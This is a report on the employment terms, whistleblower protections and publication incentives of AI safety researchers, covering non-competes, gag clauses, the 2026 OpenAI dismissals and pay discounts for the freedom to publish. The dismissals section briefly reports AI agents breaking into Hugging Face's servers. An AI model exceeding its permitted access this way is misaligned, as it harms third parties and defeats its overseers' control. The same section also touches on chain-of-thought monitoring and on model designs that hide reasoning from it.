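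On 9 October 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to restrict non-competes. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The Government Renews Its Pledge To Restrict Non-compete Clauses* (2026), he compared the plan to the Bosman ruling, the 1995 court decision that let footballers change clubs without a transfer fee once their contracts ended. The government has not published the details, and the Budget later that month added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. An earlier government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but never enacted it.

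When Mishcon de Reya surveyed its employer clients, most wanted no change to the rules on non-competes. The least unpopular reform was a limit on their length, preferably six or 12 months. The founders who lobbied for reform also complained about long notice periods and garden leave. If the new law covers only non-competes, employers could respond by lengthening notice periods.

### How much non-competes reduce mobility

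The best-known causal evidence on non-competes comes from Michigan, which had long refused to enforce them. In 1985 its legislature passed an antitrust law that repealed the ban, apparently without noticing. Employers had not lobbied for the change and workers had no reason to expect it, so the repeal was unlikely to be a response to how often people in Michigan were already changing jobs.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, followed inventors through US patent records. A patent names the inventor and usually the company that owns the invention, so a later patent with a different owner suggests that the inventor changed jobs. They used difference-in-differences to compare inventors in Michigan with those in other states that continued not to enforce non-competes.

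Job mobility among inventors in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states. For every 100 inventors who would otherwise have changed employer, about 92 did. The fall was roughly twice as large among inventors with skills specific to one firm and among specialists in narrow technical fields.

The method misses anyone who moved and never patented again. Michigan's economy also depended heavily on car makers, although the study adjusted for changes in that industry. The estimates cover all inventors, including the many who had signed no non-compete, so the legal change probably had a larger effect on those who had signed one. AI safety researchers rarely patent, but many are specialists with few possible employers, so if the pattern carries over at all, the larger estimates are the better guide to their situation.

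In a later study of the same event, *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming found that enforcement made Michigan's inventors more likely to leave for states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect was stronger among inventors whose work had more impact and who collaborated more. Non-competes can therefore keep inventors at a company but also give those with more influential work a reason to leave the state.

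Hawaii made the opposite change in 2015, when it banned non-competes for technology workers. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the ban raised these workers' mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Hawaii has a small technology industry, but the result is similar in size to Michigan's. None of these studies separates AI researchers from other technical workers.

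### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its researchers work under English law. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing former employees, that some DeepMind staff in Britain had six-month non-competes and some senior researchers had year-long ones. Google said it used the clauses selectively to protect its legitimate interests. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week for help escaping their notice periods and non-competes, and he advised people not to sign such contracts.

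This evidence is anecdotal, and de Freitas was recruiting for a competitor. It doesn't show how many researchers stayed because of a clause. Some of those who left reportedly received pay while they waited, which makes the restriction closer to garden leave. A six-month legal limit would not affect the shorter clauses but would halve the longer ones.

DeepMind's British contracts also restrict criticism. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC that she was barred for life from criticising the company. Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who also left over military work, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. He said it contained no exemption for whistleblowing, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

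Other staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it. On 30 October a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and a spokesperson later said that new contracts no longer restricted criticism after employment. Existing contracts did not change, and the staff quoted in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* wanted Google to delete the clause from those too. An executive's assurance is easier to withdraw than a contract, so a researcher who plans to criticise the company may reasonably want the change in writing.

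The clause may never have been enforceable against whistleblowers. One employee said that, if so, its purpose was intimidation. According to the Law Gazette, the UK government made a similar point about non-competes in a November 2025 working paper, saying that workers who fear legal action may obey a clause that a court would reject.

### Trade-secret suits

A company that cannot enforce a non-compete can still sue over trade secrets. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer in California, accusing him of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The order restricted him much as a non-compete would have, although non-competes are void in California.

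In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. The judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to file a new one.

The two outcomes suggest that a researcher is much safer legally if they take no files. US federal trade-secret law also bars courts from blocking someone from a new job merely because of what they know. But lawsuits are expensive and slow, so a small nonprofit may hesitate to hire a researcher whose former employer is likely to sue, even if the researcher has done nothing wrong.

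### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that most of them had not seen when they joined. It imposed a lifetime ban on criticising the company and forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned. Company documents also gave OpenAI wide power to block former staff from selling their shares, which can make shares in a private company nearly worthless to their holder.

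Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as AI became more capable. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. The equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth, and The New York Times later put its value at roughly $1.7 million.

Vox reported the terms on 17 May 2024. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision allowing this was a mistake and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, including one set with Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms,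 except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

Unlike the loss of unvested shares, the threat affected only departing researchers who wanted to speak, and they stood to lose all the shares they had already earned. The agreement therefore did little to stop people from joining a rival, but it could strongly discourage them from leaving in order to speak. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that at least one person valued speaking more than a very large sum. Those who signed could not explain why at the time, so nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have spoken.

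### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. The dispute is over what the researchers were allowed to tell outsiders. All three had worked on preserving the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many AI models write out before they answer, which lets people check what a model is doing.

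A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes the months before the dismissals. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR conduct a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the records. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

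Balesni was meanwhile pressing AI companies to agree to avoid designs that would hide a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about this, and that he removed company secrets from his proposal before sharing it.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. About a week later the company fired all three.

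OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

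The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI and received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

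Wang says OpenAI told her she was losing her job for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the company to remove it. She says she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem but did not say publicly what was.

Both sides agree that Korbak and Balesni talked to an outside safety researcher and that OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its model designs. They disagree about whether the two revealed anything secret and whether they had permission to communicate as they did. Without the messages or the text of the policies, an outsider cannot settle either point. OpenAI may have had a valid reason to dismiss them and still have enforced its rules more strictly against critics than against other staff. Records of how it treated similar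 breaches by other staff would help test this, but none are public.

OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. This case helps explain why many people outside the company distrusted its account in 2026, but it is not evidence about what happened then.

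Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could affect staff who remain. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and there is no independent survey of OpenAI's staff. But his claim is plausible, because people who are unsure what a rule forbids tend to avoid anything close to it. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a newsletter post by thezvi that criticised the company.

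Anthropic has since written down a rule of this kind. It announced that METR's staff would have access to its systems similar to an employee's, and told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model architectures. The exceptions include the subject of the OpenAI dispute, but employees can at least tell in advance what they may not share.

### What whistleblower law protects

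Whistleblower laws override some of these contracts, but only when certain people report certain subjects to certain recipients. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the most relevant to AI safety researchers. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop "covered employees" from reporting a catastrophic risk, and from retaliating against those who do. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

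The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers only some causes, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control.

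An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This burden on the company helps the employee substantially, because the employer usually holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and when deciding whether to, it must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up.

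Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made a report every month, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. Reports that reach state agencies are exempt from public records requests, so a concern may reach officials without becoming public.

The law has several gaps:

- **Recipients.** It protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues. Journalists, the public and nonprofits such as METR are not on the list.
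- **People.** It excludes contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. Early drafts included them, along with board members, but amendments in early September 2025 took them out, according to the San Francisco Public Press.
- **Companies.** It applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only OpenAI and xAI from public information.
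- **Subjects.** A researcher may not be able to tell whether a new kind of danger would kill 50 people in one incident, and LawAI expects this uncertainty to deter reports.

State penalties for retaliation are also small, at up to $10,000 per violation. LawAI argues that a private lawsuit could be a stronger deterrent because the employee could win damages. But Tech Policy Press notes that SB 53 itself does not provide for compensatory or punitive damages, and predicts long disputes over what a worker can recover.

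In the OpenAI dismissals, SB 53 would not protect Korbak's messages to Greenblatt as such. Balesni's discussions with a board member and a senior executive come closer to what the law covers. To use it, he would need reasonable grounds to believe that the designs he opposed created a catastrophic risk, and evidence that raising the matter contributed to his dismissal.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower statute protects every employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53, to the government or a manager. For example, if a large developer makes a false public statement about its safety practices, a software engineer with no safety duties can report it. Federal trade-secret law also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

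In Britain, the Employment Rights Act voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health and safety, or another listed failure. The danger does not have to threaten a minimum number of lives. But criticism of a company's strategy or its military contracts may not fall into any of these categories. A worker who goes to the press also has to meet stricter conditions than one who goes to the employer.

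### Effects on people who have not yet joined

A restriction that keeps people at a company can also make others less willing to join. Suppose a recruit sees a 40% chance of wanting to leave within two years, and an unpaid non-compete would then cost them $165,000. Their expected cost is $66,000, so the employer would have to pay about $33,000 a year more over the two years to make the job as attractive as one without the clause. If the recruit would instead get paid garden leave, at a cost to them of $15,000, the extra pay needed falls to $3,000 a year.

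The calculation assumes that applicants know what they are signing, but many evidently do not. Some DeepMind staff learned of the lifetime ban on criticism only after a former colleague mentioned it on the BBC, and OpenAI showed people its exit terms when they were already leaving. Terms that applicants don't know about cannot deter them from joining but can still restrain them as employees. Once the terms become public, later applicants can consider them, but existing staff have already signed.

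This gives a company a reason to improve its terms for new hires first. Google did that with its non-disparagement clause, though changing a standard form is also easier than amending every existing contract. Applicants for safety jobs may care especially about these terms, because many of them want to be free to leave or speak publicly if they come to think their employer is acting dangerously. A well-paid engineer who only wants to work on large models has less reason to care.

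## How much pay researchers give up to be able to publish

Some applicants will probably ask for more money to work at a company that keeps its research secret, and researchers may accept a lower salary at one that lets them publish. Economists have estimated this pay difference, called a compensating differential, for biologists and for new PhDs in science and engineering. If it is large, a university or nonprofit can use the freedom to publish to make up for a smaller salary.

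### Why average salaries mislead

Comparing salaries at companies that allow publishing with salaries at companies that don't can hide the pay researchers give up, because abler researchers, who can earn more at either kind of company, may be more likely to take the open jobs. For example, secretive companies might offer an able biologist $100,000 and a less able one $70,000, while open companies offer each of them 20% less. If the able biologist takes an open job at $80,000 and the other takes a secretive job at $70,000, open companies appear to pay $10,000 more, although both biologists face the same 20% discount.

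Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, explains why the best scientists tend to end up in jobs that let them publish. Credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first, and a few very able scientists get most of that credit, so they gain the most from being allowed to publish. Companies also gain more from allowing publication when their scientists are good, because outsiders invite respected scientists to conferences and ask them to review new work, which lets the company hear about discoveries early.

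If that early access makes the company more productive, its scientists may bargain for part of the gain, which pushes their pay up. Stern's model combines the two effects:

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβ − α)S

Here w is the salary and γ is the scientist's ability. S is 1 if the company is open, meaning that it lets its scientists publish, and 0 if it isn't. A unit of ability earns β₀ at a company that isn't open. The term β is the value that openness adds per unit of ability, φ is the share of this value that scientists win in bargaining, and α is what openness is worth to the scientists. Open companies pay less if α is larger than φβ.

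For example, a scientist might value being able to publish at $25,000 a year, and the company, which also gains from publication, might pass on $5,000 of its gain as higher salary. The open job would then pay $20,000 less than the secretive one. Whenever companies share these gains, the salary difference understates how much scientists value publishing.

Controlling for education can't remove the effect of ability, because everyone in this market has a PhD. Economists sometimes instead follow people who change jobs, but those people may have left because their old job suited them badly, so their experience is a poor guide to everyone else's.

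### Several offers to the same biologist

Many researchers looking for a first permanent job receive several offers before they accept one. Stern realised that comparing these offers would rule out ability as the reason one pays more than another, because they go to the same person at the same time.

Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with PhDs, mostly postdocs, who were looking for permanent research jobs. Of the 107 respondents, 66 had received more than one research job offer, and those 66 reported 166 offers in total. The offers came from established companies, start-ups, medical centres, universities and government laboratories, and the average salary offered was about $62,000.

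Stern had salary figures for 123 of these offers and used them to estimate how pay varied with permission to publish. The calculation gave each biologist a separate baseline to account for everything that stayed the same across that person's offers. The table shows Stern's estimates, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Comparison | Estimate | Pay where publishing is allowed |
|---|---|---|
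| Between different people | +0.03 | 3% higher, but indistinguishable from no difference |
| Between offers to the same person | −0.27 | 24% lower |
| Same person, adjusted for type of employer | −0.18 | 16% lower |
| Same person, academic offers excluded | −0.14 | 13% lower |

Job offers that allow publishing pay less than the same person's other offers, but a standard comparison between people shows no discount. Stern put the average discount at 25%. The last row is the most relevant to a choice between two companies, but it is the weakest statistically.

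The same-person estimate of 24% comes from about ten people at most, because it can only use biologists who had both offers that allowed publishing and offers that did not. About 91% of the offers allowed it, and only about ten did not. The margin of error is therefore wide, and the data are compatible with anything from about 5% to 38%.

A company that forbids publishing may pay more for other reasons, such as to make up for duller work. When Stern adjusted for promotion prospects, signing bonuses and stock options, the estimate moved only from −0.27 to −0.24, but a survey can't measure everything that makes a job unpleasant.

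Permission to publish tends to come with other freedoms. Offers also paid less when they let biologists continue their postdoctoral projects or gave them stronger incentives to publish. When Stern included all of these in one calculation, the separate effect of permission shrank to −0.06, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. The 25% may therefore be the pay biologists give up to work much as academics do, which includes more than publishing papers. If so, an AI company that blocks papers but lets researchers choose their own projects might have to pay them a smaller premium than Stern's figure suggests.

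Scientists may also want more pay if they have to give up control over their projects. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), lecture notes for an MIT economics course, describes a model that Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein built on Stern's finding. In the model, a company decides what its scientists work on, and z is the amount of pay that would make up for being given a project the scientist wouldn't have chosen. If q is the chance that the scientist would have chosen the company's project anyway, the company has to pay an extra (1 − q)z. If z is $50,000, that is $10,000 for a scientist who agrees with the company 80% of the time and $40,000 for one who agrees 20% of the time. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who shares a lab's research priorities would be cheaper to hire than an equally good one who doesn't.

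### Why later writers say 20%

Stern published a revised version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* in a journal in 2004, and many later accounts give the discount as 20%. The 2004 abstract doesn't state a percentage. According to Williams's notes, the relevant estimate in that version is −0.19, which she reads as a discount of about 20%. An exact conversion gives 17%. Ganguli's *The Supply of Innovators / Immigration & Innovation* (2024) gives a range of 20–25% to cover both versions.

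The two figures probably differ because each version emphasised a different estimate from much the same data. Both versions use the same 66 people, and the number of offers fell only from 166 to 164. The 1999 paper also contained estimates close to −0.19 once Stern adjusted for the type of employer, and it gave 20% as roughly the middle of all its results. For a choice between employers of the same type, 20% or a little less is the better figure.

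The published version also tested some of the method's assumptions. People with one offer looked similar to people with several, and the jobs that biologists accepted looked similar to those they turned down, according to Williams. These checks make it less likely that the result comes from an unusual group of candidates or from offers that nobody took seriously, but they can't make up for the small number of offers that banned publishing.

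### What new PhDs ask for

*The Price of Silence* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011) surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists to measure how much individuals differ in the pay they would give up to publish. The survey asked for the lowest salary each person would accept for a research job in industry, and varied how much the company let its scientists publish while keeping the rest of the job the same. Someone who would take $90,000 with publishing and $105,000 without it puts a price of $15,000 on being able to publish.

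The answers varied widely. Some of the scientists would give up publishing for no extra pay, and a few seemed to regard writing papers as a burden. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), a later survey of more than 1,900 PhD candidates across science and engineering, found that almost no amount of money would persuade some of them to give up publishing. But among those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would give it up for no extra pay.

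Part of the explanation is that people choose a sector that suits them. In *A taste for science?*, Roach and Sauermann (2010) report that PhD students who prefer industry care more about salary and access to resources, and have a weaker "taste for science", than those who prefer academia. The people a company interviews are therefore not typical of scientists, and an estimate based on how much professors value publishing would overstate what the company has to pay.

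How much extra pay scientists want in exchange for not publishing also depends on why they want to publish. In the life-science survey, Sauermann and Roach found that scientists who see papers mainly as a way to get a better job ask for less than those who want to advance knowledge. They suggest that for the first group, higher pay now can replace higher pay later. An AI researcher might reason the same way, because a paper at a leading AI conference raises the chance of a move to a top technology company, according to *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*. But higher pay does little for a safety researcher who wants other labs to adopt a method, unless the company also releases the method.

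These surveys cover many more people than Stern's study, and every respondent considered both jobs that allowed publishing and jobs that banned it. But the jobs were hypothetical, so respondents didn't have to turn down a real salary to say that no salary would make them give up publishing. Stern used real offers, although only a few of them banned publishing.

The two sets of findings are also hard to reconcile. If over a third of likely applicants would give up publishing without extra pay, and only about 9% of jobs require them to, secretive companies should be able to fill those jobs without paying more. Stern found that they did pay more. They may not have known which applicants cared about publishing, or they may have wanted particular people who did. Stern's biologists had also mostly stayed in academic research for several years after their PhDs, and may have cared more about publishing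 than the average applicant.

### Hiring people who don't mind secrecy

The premium an employer must pay researchers to give up publishing depends on how many it needs to hire. Suppose ten equally good researchers apply to a lab that does not allow papers. Four would give up publishing for no extra pay, five want an extra $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 a year respectively, and one would refuse at any salary. The lab can hire four people without paying a premium. To hire seven, it has to offer an extra $30,000, and if it pays everyone the same, the premiums total $210,000 a year.

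In practice, the applicants differ in ability. In the 2014 survey, candidates who rated their own ability highly or trained at top institutions asked for more pay to give up publishing. The lab that hires the four applicants who ask for the least may therefore miss the best ones. Sauermann and Roach argue that a company is unlikely to recruit top scientists unless it lets them publish.

The stay-or-leave model could not show whether the people who leave because of a strict publication rule are also the more skilled. The surveys suggest that they often are. However, self-rated ability and a famous university are imperfect measures of skill, and the surveys cover people about to enter the job market rather than experienced researchers whose employer has just changed its rules.

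*Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2011) reports that abler scientists expect higher salaries whether or not a company lets them publish. For example, a company that allows publication might pay $100,000 for an average scientist and $120,000 for an excellent one, while a company that doesn't might pay $105,000 and $145,000. Allowing publication would then save $5,000 on the average scientist and $25,000 on the excellent one, but the excellent one would still cost more at either company.

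Stern calculated that if salaries are two-thirds of a company's research costs, paying scientists 20% less in exchange for letting them publish would allow it to employ almost 15% more scientists of the same quality. A company therefore has a financial reason to allow publication even if it has no interest in open science. But it has to weigh the saving against what its rivals could learn from the papers, which at a frontier lab may be worth far more than the payroll.

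Some companies want their scientists to publish, to gain contacts or a reputation, but find that many of the people they hired would rather not. These companies may have to pay bonuses for papers. Only researchers who value publishing will accept lower pay to be able to do it.

### Comparing the discount with AI pay

In 2021 the best-paid 1% of publishing AI researchers earned about $1.94 million in industry and $392,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars, according to *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. A 25% cut to the industry figure would leave about $1.46 million, still 3.7 times the academic one. Industry pay would have to fall by about 80% to equal academic pay.

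The gap compares different people, so it does not show what any one researcher would gain by moving. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) reports that the pay gap between academic and industrial scientists fell from 28% to 13% after adjustments for personal characteristics and choice of sector. The industry figure for AI also describes researchers who publish, so some of them may already be accepting less pay to be able to do so.

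People who move between the two sectors offer a closer comparison. AI researchers who leave academia for business earn 63% more than similar researchers who change jobs within academia, according to bb.lv's *AI Specialists Earn a Couple of Million USD a Year* (2026). Even for these researchers, the freedom to publish would not make up for the difference in pay if they valued it as Stern's biologists did, because they would still earn 22% more after a 25% cut.

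It is also unclear whether a percentage from biology carries over to salaries this high. A quarter of the average salary in Stern's sample was about $15,500, or roughly $30,000 in 2026 prices. If researchers value publishing at that fixed sum, they would give up about 10% of a $300,000 salary but only about 1.5% of a $1.94 million salary. If they value it at a fixed percentage, the top AI researcher would give up $485,000 a year, more than the top academic salary.

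The amount researchers will give up to publish probably rises with their pay, since people who earn more can afford to give up more for work they like, but there must be a limit. Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Berkman Klein Center's *How sky-high AI pay warps science* (2026). A 25% discount on that would be over $15 million a year, and probably few people value their papers that highly. New PhDs in AI-related fields were already getting offers in the high six figures, and sometimes seven, in 2025, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025).

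The discount matters more when salaries are closer together. In the example for the stay-or-leave model, one job paid $300,000 and the more open job paid $260,000, or 13% less, which matches Stern's estimate for non-academic offers. A researcher who valued openness as much as the typical biologist would find the two jobs about equally attractive, so a small change in either publication policy could decide between them. An employer that pays slightly less than a frontier lab can compete by offering the freedom to publish, but one that pays a fifth as much needs to offer other benefits too.

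There appears to be no comparable estimate for AI researchers, or for safety researchers in particular. The closest example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who was willing to lose about $1.7 million in OpenAI equity, but he is only one person, and he wanted to be free to criticise a former employer rather than to publish papers.

Repeating Stern's survey among AI researchers would be difficult because few companies train frontier models, and much of the pay they offer is equity whose value nobody knows in advance. These companies also seldom simply allow or forbid publication, so two candidates with the same offer could expect to publish very different amounts. Sauermann and Roach's method would be easier to use, since it only requires asking safety researchers what salary they would accept under different rules. Safety researchers might value publishing more than the biologists did, since some want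 every lab to use their methods, or less, since others would welcome a strict review.

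## How publications move researchers from universities to companies

Publishing helps a researcher's career partly because a paper shows other employers what its author can do, which can bring job offers the author would not otherwise get. A company that allows publication may therefore find it easier to hire researchers, but it also shows its competitors whom to recruit. Economists have measured how papers affect computer scientists' careers and how much researchers publish after moving from a university to a company. Their data cover AI researchers or computer scientists in general and do not identify those who work on AI safety.

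### What a paper tells other employers

An employer considering an outsider has to judge from the person's degree, references and public work. Wu (2023), in *Reveal or Conceal?*, models how employers revise that judgement when a paper appears. In simplified form:

belief after a paper = πh ÷ (πh + (1 − π)l)

Here π is the employers' initial estimate of the probability that the researcher has high ability, h is the chance that a high-ability researcher produces a paper in a given year, and l is the chance that any other researcher does. If π is 30%, h is 50% and l is 20%, a paper raises the employers' estimate to 0.15 ÷ 0.29, or 52%, and a year without a paper lowers it to 21%.

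The researcher's current employer knows more than its competitors, because it can tell whether the work is valuable enough to patent. Suppose half of the papers by high-ability researchers lead to a patent application, compared with a fifth of the papers by everyone else. A company that has applied for a patent would then estimate a 73% probability that the researcher has high ability, while competitors that have seen only the paper would still estimate 52%.

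US patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months, which let Wu test whether this difference in knowledge affects careers. She matched the job histories of more than 40,000 people with computer science PhDs to their papers and patent applications. About 24% of papers by industry authors had a matching application from around the same time.

The clearest results are for people at companies other than Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Apple. People with a new paper but no matching patent application were 27% more likely than similar coworkers without a paper to change employer within a year, and 51% more likely to move to one of the six. Authors who also had a matching application were at first less likely to move than authors with only a paper. Once the applications became public, these authors were 35% more likely to move to one of the six. In a later summary of the study,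 Wu reported a larger effect of a paper, saying that authors were twice as likely as similar coworkers to move to a top technology company in the next year.

The delay before researchers leave is good evidence that outside employers respond to what they can see. If researchers with patented work left simply because they were more ambitious, they would have no obvious reason to wait for the application to become public. They should not need to stay to get credit for the invention, because US law requires an application to name every inventor, including those who have left.

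This creates a problem for an employer that wants to keep its staff by letting them publish. In the stay-or-leave model, the researcher's present job was worth $330,000 and the outside offer was worth $335,000. If the employer lets the researcher publish half of the work instead of 30%, the present job is worth $350,000 and the researcher stays. But if the extra papers lead the rival to offer $20,000 more, the outside job is worth $355,000 and the researcher leaves.

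Companies that can't match competitors' offers have a reason to limit how much research their staff do. In Wu's model, less productive companies pay less, lose more people and assign fewer research tasks, because research would reveal their best employees to competitors. A publication ban could also hide those employees while letting the research continue, although Wu did not study bans.

The signal may also explain part of the pay that scientists give up to publish. In an extension of the model, able researchers accept lower pay early in their careers for more research time, because the results improve their later job offers. These researchers may care much less about publishing once they are well known.

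### Accepted and rejected authors at ICLR

People who publish differ from people who don't, so comparing them can't show how much publishing itself mattered. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) comes closer by comparing people who all submitted papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR is one of the three leading AI conferences, and it releases every submission, referee report and decision, including those for rejected papers.

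Three or four referees score each ICLR paper, and a 6 means "marginally accept". Editors accepted more than 80% of papers that averaged above 6.5 and rejected most of those below 5, but their decisions on papers in between were hard to predict. Another leading conference, NeurIPS, tested its consistency in 2014 by having different editors handle the same papers. When one editor accepted a paper, the other rejected it 60% of the time. Two similar authors can therefore get different decisions largely by luck.

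The study began with about 150,000 computer scientists who had published at 89 conferences and had online career profiles. For the ICLR comparison, it reports about 18,000 authors who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. The main estimates seem to use only about 5,700 authors, based on 50,994 yearly observations and nine years per author. In the year before the conference, all of these authors were working or studying outside six large technology companies, the same six as in Wu's earlier study.

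Accepted authors had better referee scores than rejected ones and were more likely to have worked at a top company before. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu corrected for this by giving more weight to rejected authors who resembled accepted ones. A rejected author with an estimated chance p of acceptance got a weight of p ÷ (1 − p), which is 4 for an 80% chance and 0.25 for a 20% chance. After weighting, the two groups matched on average in age, education, earlier jobs and most common referee score.

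They then used difference-in-differences to compare how often each group moved to the six companies. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of them by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. Across different methods, they put the effect at 2 to 6 points within three years. The table gives the average effect over those three years, with 95% ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

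| Position before the conference | Increase in working at a top company (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone outside the six companies | 4.4 | 1.5 to 7.2 |
| Students and postdocs | 5.7 | 1.2 to 10.3 |
| Staff at other companies | 4.2 | −1.6 to 9.9 |
| Other academics | 1.7 | −0.2 to 3.6 |

The evidence is strongest for students and postdocs, who have few other ways to show employers what they can do. The estimated range for staff at other companies is wide enough to include no effect.

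Acceptance also seemed to lead men and women to different kinds of employer. Three years later, accepted male students and postdocs were 9.4 percentage points more likely to work at a top company, while women saw no lasting increase. One to two years after the conference, accepted women were instead about 7 percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track university post, which can become permanent. The comparison included only 728 women, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

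These estimates depend on two assumptions. The first is that accepted and rejected authors with the same observed characteristics would have had similar careers if ICLR had made the same decision about both. The second is that nobody's characteristics made acceptance certain, so every accepted author has comparable rejected authors.

The first assumption is weaker than the second. Even after the weighting, accepted papers had an average score of 6.54 and rejected ones 6.16, and editors may have noticed strengths that the scores didn't reflect. Because the weighting used job histories, it made the groups match on employment at top companies in the three years before the conference, so that match is not evidence for the assumption. Pairing 1,263 accepted authors with 1,263 similar rejected ones gave similar but less precise estimates.

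An ICLR rejection also restricts researchers less than an employer's refusal to let them publish. Anyone could read the rejected papers online, and their authors could submit them elsewhere. A researcher whose employer refuses permission has no paper to show. A publication ban could therefore affect job offers more than the ICLR figures suggest.

Companies clearly expect to recruit at these conferences. Sponsors paid ICLR $5,000 to $100,000 for exposure, which usually included a booth and often recruiting events. Students and postdocs whose papers were accepted became about 10 percentage points more likely to work for a sponsor within three years, although most of that increase came from the six large companies, which sponsor the conference nearly every year.

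### Who moves to industry

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that the share of AI researchers working in US industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. They linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau employment records, which show where people work and what they earn even if they stop publishing. They count every employer outside higher education as "industry", which would include nonprofit safety organisations.

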